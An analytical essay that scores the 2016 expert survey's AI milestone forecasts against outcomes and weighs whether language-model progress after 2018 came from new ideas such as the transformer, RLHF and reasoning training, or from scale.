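Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts yet, but the 2016 team also asked about 32 narrower tasks, or milestones, and AI systems have since done some of them. The milestone forecasts are evidence of how well machine learning researchers foresaw the near future of their field. Like the HLMI dates, they are much weaker evidence about methods.

### How the team asked

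Each respondent considered only four milestones, so the samples were small. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports forecasts from 42 people for the school essay and from 24 for the video game StarCraft 2.

Respondents estimated when each milestone would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. They had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A public demonstration therefore proves that a milestone is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean nobody tried. Demonstrations also come after a milestone becomes feasible. If a laboratory needed ten months to build a system it showed in November, the milestone was already feasible in January.

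As with HLMI, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For the essay, AI Impacts lists medians of 2, 7 and 15 years from the first group. The second group's medians were a 25 percent chance within 10 years and a 50 percent chance within 20. The essay therefore had a 50 percent chance by 2023 in the first format and by 2036 in the second.

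Nobody knows why the formats give different dates. The questions may suggest a timescale. Someone who has to name a year for a 10 percent chance will probably start with a near one, while someone who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" may conclude that decades are a normal wait. But people given fixed years didn't always forecast later dates. For transcribing speech in a noisy room, they gave a 65 percent chance within ten years, while people given fixed probabilities said a 50 percent chance was ten years away.

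The team's average of both formats gave 9.6 years for the essay milestone. The forecasts also depend on the method of averaging. For beating professional game testers at all Atari video games, the team's method gave 8.8 years, or early 2025, while *Forecasting AI Progress* combined the 2016 answers differently and got late 2033.

### Twelve forecasts

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded all 32 milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a task he called "hard and subjective". The table gives his verdicts for 12 of them, except where it says "disputed". The forecasts are the first group's medians, in years from 2016.

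| Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% | By mid-2021 | By early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Met in 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | Not met | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 2 | 5 | 10 | Not met | Not met |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 3 | 5 | 10 | Not met | Met in 2022 |
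| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | Not met | Not met |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2 | 7 | 15 | Not met | Met in 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 3 | 7 | 15 | Not met | Not met |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 5 | 10 | 15 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 3 | 10 | 20 | Met some time in 2021 | Met |
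| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 10 | 30 | 50 | Not met | Not met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | Not met | Not met |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 10 | 50 | 90 | Not met | Not met |

AI has advanced quickly since early 2023, especially in mathematics, so the last column doesn't describe the position in 2026.

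Several verdicts depend on how strictly the milestones are read. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em in July 2019 but never won the World Series of Poker. Alexander's three judges all counted the milestone as met, which was reasonable because it asked only for play "well enough to win".

DeepMind's AlphaStar narrowly missed the StarCraft milestone in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, it reached the top 0.15 percent of players on the European server but didn't beat the very best. The milestone also required the program to play from a video of the screen.

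*Forecasting AI Progress* counts the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, a program that beat the standard human benchmark. Alexander counts it as unmet. He doesn't explain why, but the benchmark has only 57 games and the milestone covers "all Atari games".

The Python milestone was harder than its short name suggests, because the system was supposed to receive only a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists going through quicksort, a common sorting method. From these it had to work out the procedure and write the code. A language model trained on text from the internet has probably seen quicksort many times, so it can produce the code without working out the procedure. Under a strict reading, such a model hasn't met the milestone, although it is more useful to a programmer than the system the team described.

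The essay had to receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a reader gave a history essay by GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, a 5 or perhaps a 6, which wasn't quite a high mark. The post's author thought that GPT-4, the next model, met the standard, but he hadn't looked into it in depth.

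The milestone for Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, may have been feasible for years without anyone finding out. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that mostly academic laboratories with modest computing power have won the annual competition for Angry Birds programs. No large company seems to have made a serious attempt.

### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over many forecasts is called the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

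The first group gave the essay a 10 percent chance within two years and a 50 percent chance within seven. A straight line between those points gives the chance within five years, by mid-2021:

10% + (5 − 2)/(7 − 2) × 40% = 34%

No program had met the milestone by then, so the squared error is 0.34<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.12. If one had, the error would have been 0.66<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.44.

The second group's 25 percent chance within ten years implies about 12.5 percent within five, for an error of 0.02. At the ten-year mark, in mid-2026, the first group's answers imply a 65 percent chance and the second group's 25 percent. If GPT-4 met the milestone in 2023, the errors are 0.12 and 0.56, and the second group looks worse. The choice of deadline can therefore change which format looks more accurate.

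The same method gives the following mid-2021 scores for all 12 milestones. If a milestone's 10 percent date is after 2021, the line starts from zero in 2016.

| Milestone | Implied chance by mid-2021 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 82% | 0.03 |
| Angry Birds | 70% | 0.49 |
| StarCraft | 50% | 0.25 |
| Factual questions | 50% | 0.25 |
| Laundry | 44% | 0.20 |
| Essay | 34% | 0.12 |
| Translation | 30% | 0.09 |
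| Python | 21% | 0.05 if not met, 0.62 if met |
| Atari | 10% | 0.01 if not met, 0.81 if met |
| Novel | 5% | Below 0.01 |
| Theorems | 5% | Below 0.01 |
| Putnam | 3% | Below 0.01 |

Whether the Python and Atari milestones were met by mid-2021 is arguable. The average error is 0.12 if neither counts as met and 0.24 if both do. The dispute about StarCraft doesn't affect the average, because a 50 percent forecast has the same error either way.

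A milestone that is still unmet at its median date doesn't refute the forecast, since the forecaster gave it a 50 percent chance of taking longer. The typical respondent thought laundry folding had an even chance of being feasible by late 2021, but also a 10 percent chance of taking until after 2026. Robots' inability to do it in 2023 was therefore consistent with the forecast. Angry Birds is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the milestone was still unmet when its 90 percent date passed in 2022. But even a forecaster who is right about the odds will miss one in ten 90 percent dates.

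It takes a group of forecasts to show whether the probabilities were reasonable. By early 2023, nine of the 32 milestones had passed their median dates in the first format. Interpolation suggests that about six of the nine should have been met by then. Alexander counted four:

- poker
- factual questions
- sorting much longer lists than those in the training data
- grouping images of unfamiliar objects

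The five he counted as unmet were StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, telephone banking, and beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. Meeting four milestones instead of six is a small shortfall for nine forecasts, particularly since the StarCraft milestone was so nearly met.

### What other assessments found

Three published assessments judged the 2016 forecasts fairly accurate overall, although they disagreed about which milestones AI had met.

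*Forecasting AI Progress* calculated that the respondents had expected about 3.9 of the milestones it examined to be met by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven. It counted two as met, poker and Atari. Alexander's first table lists four as met by the end of 2021: poker, Python, unfamiliar images, and building a 3D scene from a video. Only poker is on both lists, probably partly because they used different standards of proof. *Forecasting AI Progress* said in 2022 that language models might already be able to write the essay or answer the factual questions, but that nobody seemed to have tested them on those milestones.

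Patrick Levermore (2023) gave the respondents a Brier score of 0.21. He judged that they had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened. To test whether they had been consistently too hopeful or too cautious, he also rescored their forecasts with the predicted waits multiplied by 1.5, which gave 0.26, and divided by 1.5, which gave 0.29. Both scores are worse, so the respondents had no large bias in either direction.

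A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, but not which ones, would do about as well. They would give each milestone a 31 percent chance, for an average squared error of (10 × 0.69<sup>2</sup> + 22 × 0.31<sup>2</sup>)/32, which is also 0.21. The respondents were good at predicting how many milestones would be met but poor at predicting which ones. Alexander's verdicts also fit this pattern. He counted as met four of the nine milestones whose median dates had passed, and seven of the other 23.

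Alexander called the accuracy of the 2016 survey "mind-boggling". He wrote that the experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, although his table seems to show at least seven in the first group. He was especially impressed that "this panel of 352 experts" had predicted the school essay for 2023. But he used only the first format, so that date came from about half of the 42 people who considered the essay. The combined date from both formats was around the start of 2026.

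He also noted that the respondents had been badly wrong only once, on Angry Birds, where the outcome fell outside their 10 to 90 percent range. But by early 2023 only three milestones (poker, unfamiliar images and Angry Birds) had reached their 90 percent dates, so most of the forecasts could not yet have been badly wrong by being too early.

### How later surveys changed the dates

The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones that *Forecasting AI Progress* compared. The date for a bestselling novel became almost 25 years earlier, moving from 2059 to 2034, and the date for the Putnam math competition became 29 years earlier. The 2019 team asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which must come after it is feasible. That change in wording should have made the dates later, so the researchers seem to have become more optimistic.

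Other changes make this less certain. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable because the team reworded so many questions. The Lego milestone, for example, ruled out specialised hardware for the robot in 2016 but allowed it in 2019. The school essay became a ten-page college essay. The second format now asked about 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, which could have led people to think in shorter periods. When people from the 2016 survey answered again in the first format, which kept the same probabilities, they gave later dates.

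The 2022 survey returned to almost exactly the 2016 questions. The table compares the median dates that Alexander gives for the two surveys.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |
| StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 |
| Factual questions | 2021 | 2026.5 |
| Laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 |
| Essay | 2023 | 2025 |
| Translation | 2023 | 2027 |
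| Atari | 2026 | 2027 |
| Python | 2026 | 2025 |
| Novel | 2046 | 2032 |
| Putnam | 2051 | 2027 |
| Theorems | 2066 | 2037 |

Respondents expected the poker milestone to take another five years, although Pluribus had beaten professionals three years earlier. Some may not have known about it, or may have thought the program had to win the actual tournament. But their forecasts were also poor for milestones that AI had not yet met. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to meet the milestones and the order in which it did.

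He suggested that many respondents were choosing a wait that sounded right more than predicting a date. If people always translate "hard, but not impossible" into six years, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Over those six years, the median milestone date moved three years later, halfway between what fixed dates (no change) and fixed waits (six years later) would produce. If he is right, the 2016 respondents may have done well partly because their usual answers happened to suit the period that followed.

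The big exceptions were the forecasts for the novel and the two mathematics milestones, which moved 14 to 29 years earlier. Researchers apparently changed their minds about how difficult these tasks were.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 21 of the 32 forecast dates had moved earlier over the previous year and 11 had moved later. On average, the dates moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the average wait had shrunk by two years. Respondents still expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove publishable theorems.

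### Which tasks came early and which came late

Alexander's first table includes six milestones that AI met four or five years before their median dates. Five of them involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The sixth was building a 3D scene from a video. (He lists the transcription and video milestones as unmet in his later tables, so the true number may be four.)

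The evidence that physical tasks came late is much weaker. Of the three that needed a robot, only laundry had passed its median date by early 2023. The other two, assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest runners over five kilometres, weren't due until 2026. Three of the five late milestones were video games, and another, telephone banking, is mostly a language task. Laboratories may have lost interest in games and left some feasible milestones undemonstrated.

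The 2016 respondents were less certain about when AI would prove theorems than about when it would match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. They gave a 10 percent chance of the first by mid-2026 and of the second by 2031. A system that matched the best Putnam entrants before 2031 would arrive earlier than the typical respondent's whole range.

The milestones that limited what a system could learn from are more relevant to the argument about missing ideas. One required a system to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. By the survey's estimate, the champion Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games and AlphaGo 100 million. Others were for a system to recognise an object from a single labelled picture, to play an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes of practice, and to translate a newly discovered language using one bilingual document.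 Alexander counted none of these as met by early 2023. Most of the early successes were on tasks that allowed unlimited training data.

This fits the complaint of Lake and colleagues, and of most of Ford's deep learning interviewees, that neural networks needed far more examples than people do. But it doesn't show that only a new idea could fix the problem. Only one of the milestones with a strict limit, the 20-minute Atari test, had passed its median date. Companies also had little commercial reason to restrict their systems to 50,000 games of Go. Some of the limits still allowed a system to train first on other games or on pictures of other objects, so a large enough network might meet those milestones by using what it had already learned.

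Angry Birds is the only late milestone for which *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a possible problem with the method. People involved in the competition suspected that deep learning was poorly suited to the task. Most entrants' modest computing power is an equally plausible explanation, and a serious attempt by a large laboratory would help distinguish between the two.

The milestone forecasts are also a poor guide to what respondents thought about human-level AI. In the 2019 survey, people who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level machine intelligence early.

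## Whether progress after 2018 came from new ideas or from scale

Most of Ford's interviewees who took a clear position on methods thought human-level AI needed something new. That belief contains three claims, and some may be true while others are false:

- (a) Human-level AI needs at least one new idea.
- (b) Deep learning will stall on language, common sense or learning from few examples until a new idea arrives.
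- (c) The idea will come from outside neural networks.

Only (a) is close to what the interviewees said outright. Claim (b) is inferred from their complaints about the neural networks of the time. Only five of the 23 clearly looked beyond neural networks, as in (c).

Whether an idea counts as new also depends on when researchers were asked. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, a year after the 2016 survey closed and eight months before Ford's first interview. It was therefore a new idea relative to the survey but not to Ford's interviews.

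### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, so a computer couldn't work on the whole sentence at once. Most of these systems also used attention to look back at relevant words. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) kept attention and removed the recurrence.

For each word, a transformer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Its attention step is:

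Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup>/√*d*<sub>k</sub>)*V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, *d*<sub>k</sub> is the length of a key, and softmax turns the similarities between queries and keys into weights that add up to 1. Chips can calculate this for every word in parallel, and the network connects any two words in one step, however far apart they are. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so processing long documents still took a lot of computation.

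The larger of the two Transformer models in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) was trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It scored 41.8 in English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system scored 41.3 and took about 50 times as much computation to train.

The transformer can reasonably be called a conceptual breakthrough, because it dropped the word-by-word processing that most language networks relied on, and it soon became the dominant design. But attention was already in use, researchers still trained the network with backpropagation, and other groups were already replacing recurrence with convolution to make networks more parallel. The transformer was a bigger change than the rectified linear unit but a smaller one than the move from hand-designed features to learned ones.

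### GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word on web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) tested it on translation, summarisation and other tasks without training it for any of them. Larger versions generally did better, but results were often poor. On one test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 answered only 4 percent of questions correctly.

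GPT-2 learned many skills from the simple objective of predicting the next word, a striking result that offered a way to avoid labelling data for every task. But next-word prediction was an old technique, and Hinton had told Ford that existing algorithms could already handle prediction, so GPT-2 is better evidence that researchers had underrated a known idea than that they had found a new one.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how steadily language models improve with size. They used a measure of error called loss. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, averaged over a text. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always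 gave it a 20 percent chance would have a loss of 1.6.

They found three power laws, each of which applies when the other two quantities aren't holding the model back:

- *L* = (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>, where *N* is the number of weights
- *L* = (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>/*D*)<sup>0.095</sup>, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training data
- *L* = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>, where *C* is the training computation in petaflop/s-days

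Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95. The improvement is small but regular, and the trends held across at least six orders of magnitude for model size and computation. By the same formula, a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights would have a loss of about 2.3, and one with 175 billion would have a loss of about 1.6. The loss falls more slowly with added computation. Halving it takes about a million times as much computation, because 2<sup>1/0.050</sup> is 2<sup>20</sup>.

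Kaplan and colleagues could change the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. The type of network mattered more. Recurrent networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones.

The scaling laws let companies estimate how much a larger model would improve before they paid for it. They were a new and important discovery about existing networks, but they didn't change how those networks learned. The formulas predict only loss, not how low the loss has to be before a model can do arithmetic or a particular job.

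OpenAI then built the 175-billion-weight model, GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), a team that included Sutskever and Amodei, described their training method as "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2's. A user could put a few English words with their French translations in the prompt, add another English word, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. On a trivia test, it answered 64 percent of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71 percent with several. Larger models often benefited more from examples.

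This was the closest networks had come to learning from a few examples, one of the main abilities that critics said they lacked. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) calls it "a new learning paradigm". However, nobody had to invent a mechanism for it, because it emerged from next-word prediction and improved with scale. Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training.

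"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, was also cautious about scaling. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge, and it was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. The researchers expected that scaling up pure prediction would "hit limits" and would probably need to be combined with another approach, such as learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning, or training on images.

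### Human feedback and reasoning

OpenAI followed the first of those suggestions on a large scale in 2022. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to give answers that the second network rates highly. A model trained only on web pages may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online, but after this training it usually tries to answer.

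The change of objective is the best argument for calling this a breakthrough. The model was no longer trained only to predict what somebody would write next, and ChatGPT depended on that change. But Brown and colleagues had already cited work on the method in 2020, and all its parts were familiar. Most of the model's knowledge still came from predicting text.

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems in writing before answering. When training on a mathematics problem with a known answer, for example, the model writes many attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. According to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, an early version of o1 reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors in a programming contest,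 while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o reached the 11th.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more training computation an ordinary model would need to match one trained to reason. It fitted a curve to the scores of ordinary models trained with different amounts of computation. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computation to match o1, although the reasoning training itself had probably added less than 20 percent. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thought the gain from reasoning training on these tests was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer.

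Reinforcement learning was an old idea, however, and Hassabis had already put his faith in scaling it up. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because better data had made them good enough to succeed sometimes by chance. Training can't reward a model for solving problems if it never solves any. On this account, scale made a known idea usable, as it had with backpropagation. About half of the gain Epoch AI measured in Anthropic's Claude models also came from letting them write more before answering, which is another way of using more computation.

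### Dividing the credit between computing power and algorithms

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the improvement came from better algorithms, usually in terms of compute-equivalent gain. A new design that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the training computation has a gain of 10.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected past results from about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the effective number of weights and the effective amount of data grow every year, even if the real numbers stay the same. The best fit implied that the computation needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, this was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in computation. Actual computation grew about a millionfold, which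 is 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

They also divided the credit with Shapley values, a technique from game theory. An algorithm may help a large network more than a small one, so its measured contribution depends on whether the analyst adds the algorithm or the extra size first. Shapley values average the contribution over every order. By this method, scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance. Scale's share was about 93 percent between an early transformer language model of 2018 and GPT-3.

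Ho and colleagues had little direct evidence for the 22,000-fold figure, because nobody had trained a small modern model that matched an old one with so little computation. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also tended to come at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The method Ho and colleagues used couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better data either.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from the transformer itself, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was a factor of 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped.

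Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and recurrent networks at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The recurrent network needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to a typical notable model of 2023 gave a factor of 352. Balancing network size and training data better also brought a gain that depended on scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most extra computation on larger networks, but a 2022 study found that size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that this correction brought a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other improvements together a 2.6-fold gain.

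The table compares these results with those of a third study, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, in which Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025.

| | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Statistical fit to past models | Small experiments, extrapolated | Small experiments |
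| Total gain | 22,000 | 3,360 | About 15 |
| Gain per year | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2 | 352 | Not measured |
| Transformer's share of the total, on a log scale | 20% | 72% | Not measured |

Gundlach and colleagues put the gap between their total and the older one from Ho and colleagues at a factor of 6.5. But their total covers eleven years, while Ho and colleagues calculated theirs from 2014. At the older estimate's rate of 2.83 times a year, the total over eleven years would be about 93,000-fold, which makes the gap a factor of nearly 28.

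The bigger disagreement is about where the gains came from. Ho and colleagues describe steady progress from many improvements. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to one new design, the transformer, and one correction, both of which became more valuable as companies spent more. By their figures, a recurrent network trained with a 2023 budget would perform like a transformer trained with 1/352 of that budget, which is roughly the budget of 2019, since budgets grew about fourfold a year. Without the transformer, progress on language might therefore have continued but been about four years behind by 2023. This assumes that engineers could have trained such large recurrent networks, which would have been difficult because these networks process text one word at a time.

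Gundlach's extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticised an earlier version for extending its results "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. The critic, who had also worked on the older estimate, admitted that a flaw in that estimate might have made progress look up to nine times too fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most gains favoured large models but suggests that researchers found those gains because they were building large models. With fixed budgets, they might have discovered more ways to improve small ones.

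Observational data can't yet show whether progress came from new ideas or from scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, had too few suitable models to check whether gains depended on scale. Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the figure in its title, while Epoch AI's best guess is about 10× per year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×.

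Patel and Han found that better data had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of only 3.7. Their earliest model was GPT-2, so the comparison starts after the transformer was introduced. They also warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little, because much of it had made larger training runs possible without saving any computation. Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress, such as filtering web pages more carefully, isn't scaling and by most standards isn't a conceptual breakthrough either, so it falls outside what Ford's interviewees were arguing about.

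None of the three studies covers training on human feedback or reinforcement learning for reasoning. They measure how efficiently a model reaches a given level of performance, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that algorithms can also make "qualitatively new capabilities" possible.

### What became of the missing ingredients

Some of the abilities that interviewees called missing arrived in an unexpected form. A model can now learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but its training still requires vast amounts of data. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considered the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job before it could automate most work. It counted this among the most compelling objections to very rapid progress, but doubted that the problem would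 prevent such progress.

The verdicts in the table are judgements.

| Ingredient | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without labels | Supplied by scale, for text | The 2025 dataset in Patel and Han's experiments consists of filtered web pages. Nobody had to label each page. |
| One model for many tasks | Mostly supplied by scale | In 2025 Epoch AI could compare the same general-purpose models on tests of science, mathematics, writing and locating photographs. |
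| Reasoning | Supplied by a new use of reinforcement learning, where answers are easy to check | Epoch AI found large gains in mathematics but hardly any in creative writing. |
| Common sense | Supplied by scale, on written tests | Patel and Han used a set of ten tests, several of them about common sense, and called them relatively easy. |
| Causal reasoning | Unsettled | Models now learn partly by acting, as Bengio wanted. DeepLearning.AI's overview reports gains of about 8 percent for a robot model rewarded for reaching its goal, but this doesn't test Pearl's counterfactuals. |
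| Learning from few examples | Supplied by scale within a prompt, still lacking in training | Forethought still treated the demand for data as a serious obstacle in September 2026. |

### How the three claims have held up

Progress between 2018 and 2023 counted against the claim that the new idea would come from outside neural networks. GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT were all neural networks trained with backpropagation, and none relied on built-in logic or causal diagrams. By 2026 the claim looks slightly stronger, because reasoning models do better when they can use calculators, search engines and other programs, and a calculator follows explicit rules. Ferrucci or Marcus could reasonably call the combination a hybrid. But the network controls when the tool runs and how its result is used, which is closer to what Bengio expected than to a symbolic system that uses networks for perception.

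As a prediction made in 2018, the claim that deep learning would stall was mostly wrong about language in those five years. GPT-3 used a design that already existed when Ford was interviewing, and it improved on earlier models mainly by being larger. The same claim made in 2016 is harder to judge, because the transformer was introduced in 2017. A supporter of the claim could say that the transformer was the missing idea, and Gundlach's results partly support that view. Common sense and learning from few examples improved too, but GPT-3's failures show that scale hadn't solved either by 2020.

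Events since 2023 fit the claim better. In late 2024, news outlets reported that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger training runs, and many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, acknowledges this mood but argues that the race to train bigger models wasn't over. Reinforcement learning for reasoning had also opened another way to make progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Scaling up prediction may have been running into the limits that Brown and colleagues expected. But the index was still rising before April 2024, so this was at most a slowdown, and the remedy, reinforcement learning, was an old idea applied in a new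 setting.

Critics reply that test scores make these gains look more general than they are. Most tests use short tasks with definite answers, and reinforcement learning needs the same kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which tested whether models could write working code for unusual problems in five attempts without outside tools. The fourth measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a change.

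*Large language models are general but not that general*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, which Ng founded, says that a model trained on the entire public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably or to adopt styles that many human editors could manage. To improve a model in a specialised field, researchers may have to find or create large amounts of data for that field. If most progress comes this way, a model could do well on hundreds of tests because companies prepared it for hundreds of subjects, and still do badly on a test in a subject they hadn't covered. That would support Koller's and Bengio's complaints about unfamiliar situations. However, reasoning training improved scores on about 90 percent of the tests that Epoch AI compared, including some that companies had probably not made a priority.

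The criticism is strongest against the claim that scale has already provided everything that was missing. It doesn't show that deep learning stalled or that the solution lies outside neural networks.

The claim that human-level AI needs at least one new idea remains untested, because researchers disagree about whether human-level AI exists. Under the 2016 survey's strict definition, which includes physical tasks, it doesn't. Under looser definitions, some researchers think current systems already qualify. If they are right, whether the claim was correct depends on when it was made and what counts as an idea. Someone who said in 2016 that a breakthrough was needed could point to the transformer, but someone who said so in 2018 would have to rely mainly on human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning, which a believer in scaling could call engineering. If human-level AI doesn't yet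 exist, progress so far can't refute the claim, because only a human-level system built without a new idea could.

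## Later studies that asked about scaling directly

Most of the hundreds of researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2025 doubted that scaling would be enough. The reasons on both sides are clearer in 25 interviews from 2019 and early 2020, in which the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer asked what limited deep learning as a route to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Scale or missing insight

Cremer thought earlier surveys had collected predicted dates without the reasons behind them, and had relied too heavily on machine learning researchers. She interviewed 25 people: eight machine learning researchers, seven computer scientists in other parts of AI, three philosophers, two psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Seven were professors and three were doctoral students. She wanted a variety of arguments and didn't try to measure how common each view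 was. She also preferred people who worked nearby or already knew the idea of HLMI, so most were based in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco area.

Her definition of HLMI was easier to meet than the one in the 2016 survey. It required one or more systems to match average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for paid work. Physical skill and cost didn't count.

One of Cremer's questions was, "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" Questions like this lead people to name limitations, so the 40 her interviewees named don't show that they were pessimistic. They all thought deep learning was useful. Some of the 40 limitations overlap because Cremer kept each person's own terms.

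The optimists stressed scale. They found it plausible that the field had already made all its basic discoveries, and that small improvements and much more computing power would be enough to reach human-level AI. They thought new skills such as planning might emerge as networks grew. One optimist said existing techniques would "certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", but also expected to need "some ingenuity and good ideas". That person was counting on a supply of modest techniques, so their view falls somewhere between the first and second positions.

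The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. They considered scaling infeasible or wasteful because each new ability seemed to need disproportionately more data. One of them had a hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere", since few of the tasks people care about have large amounts of labelled data. A few months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which weakened this argument by learning many tasks from unlabelled text.

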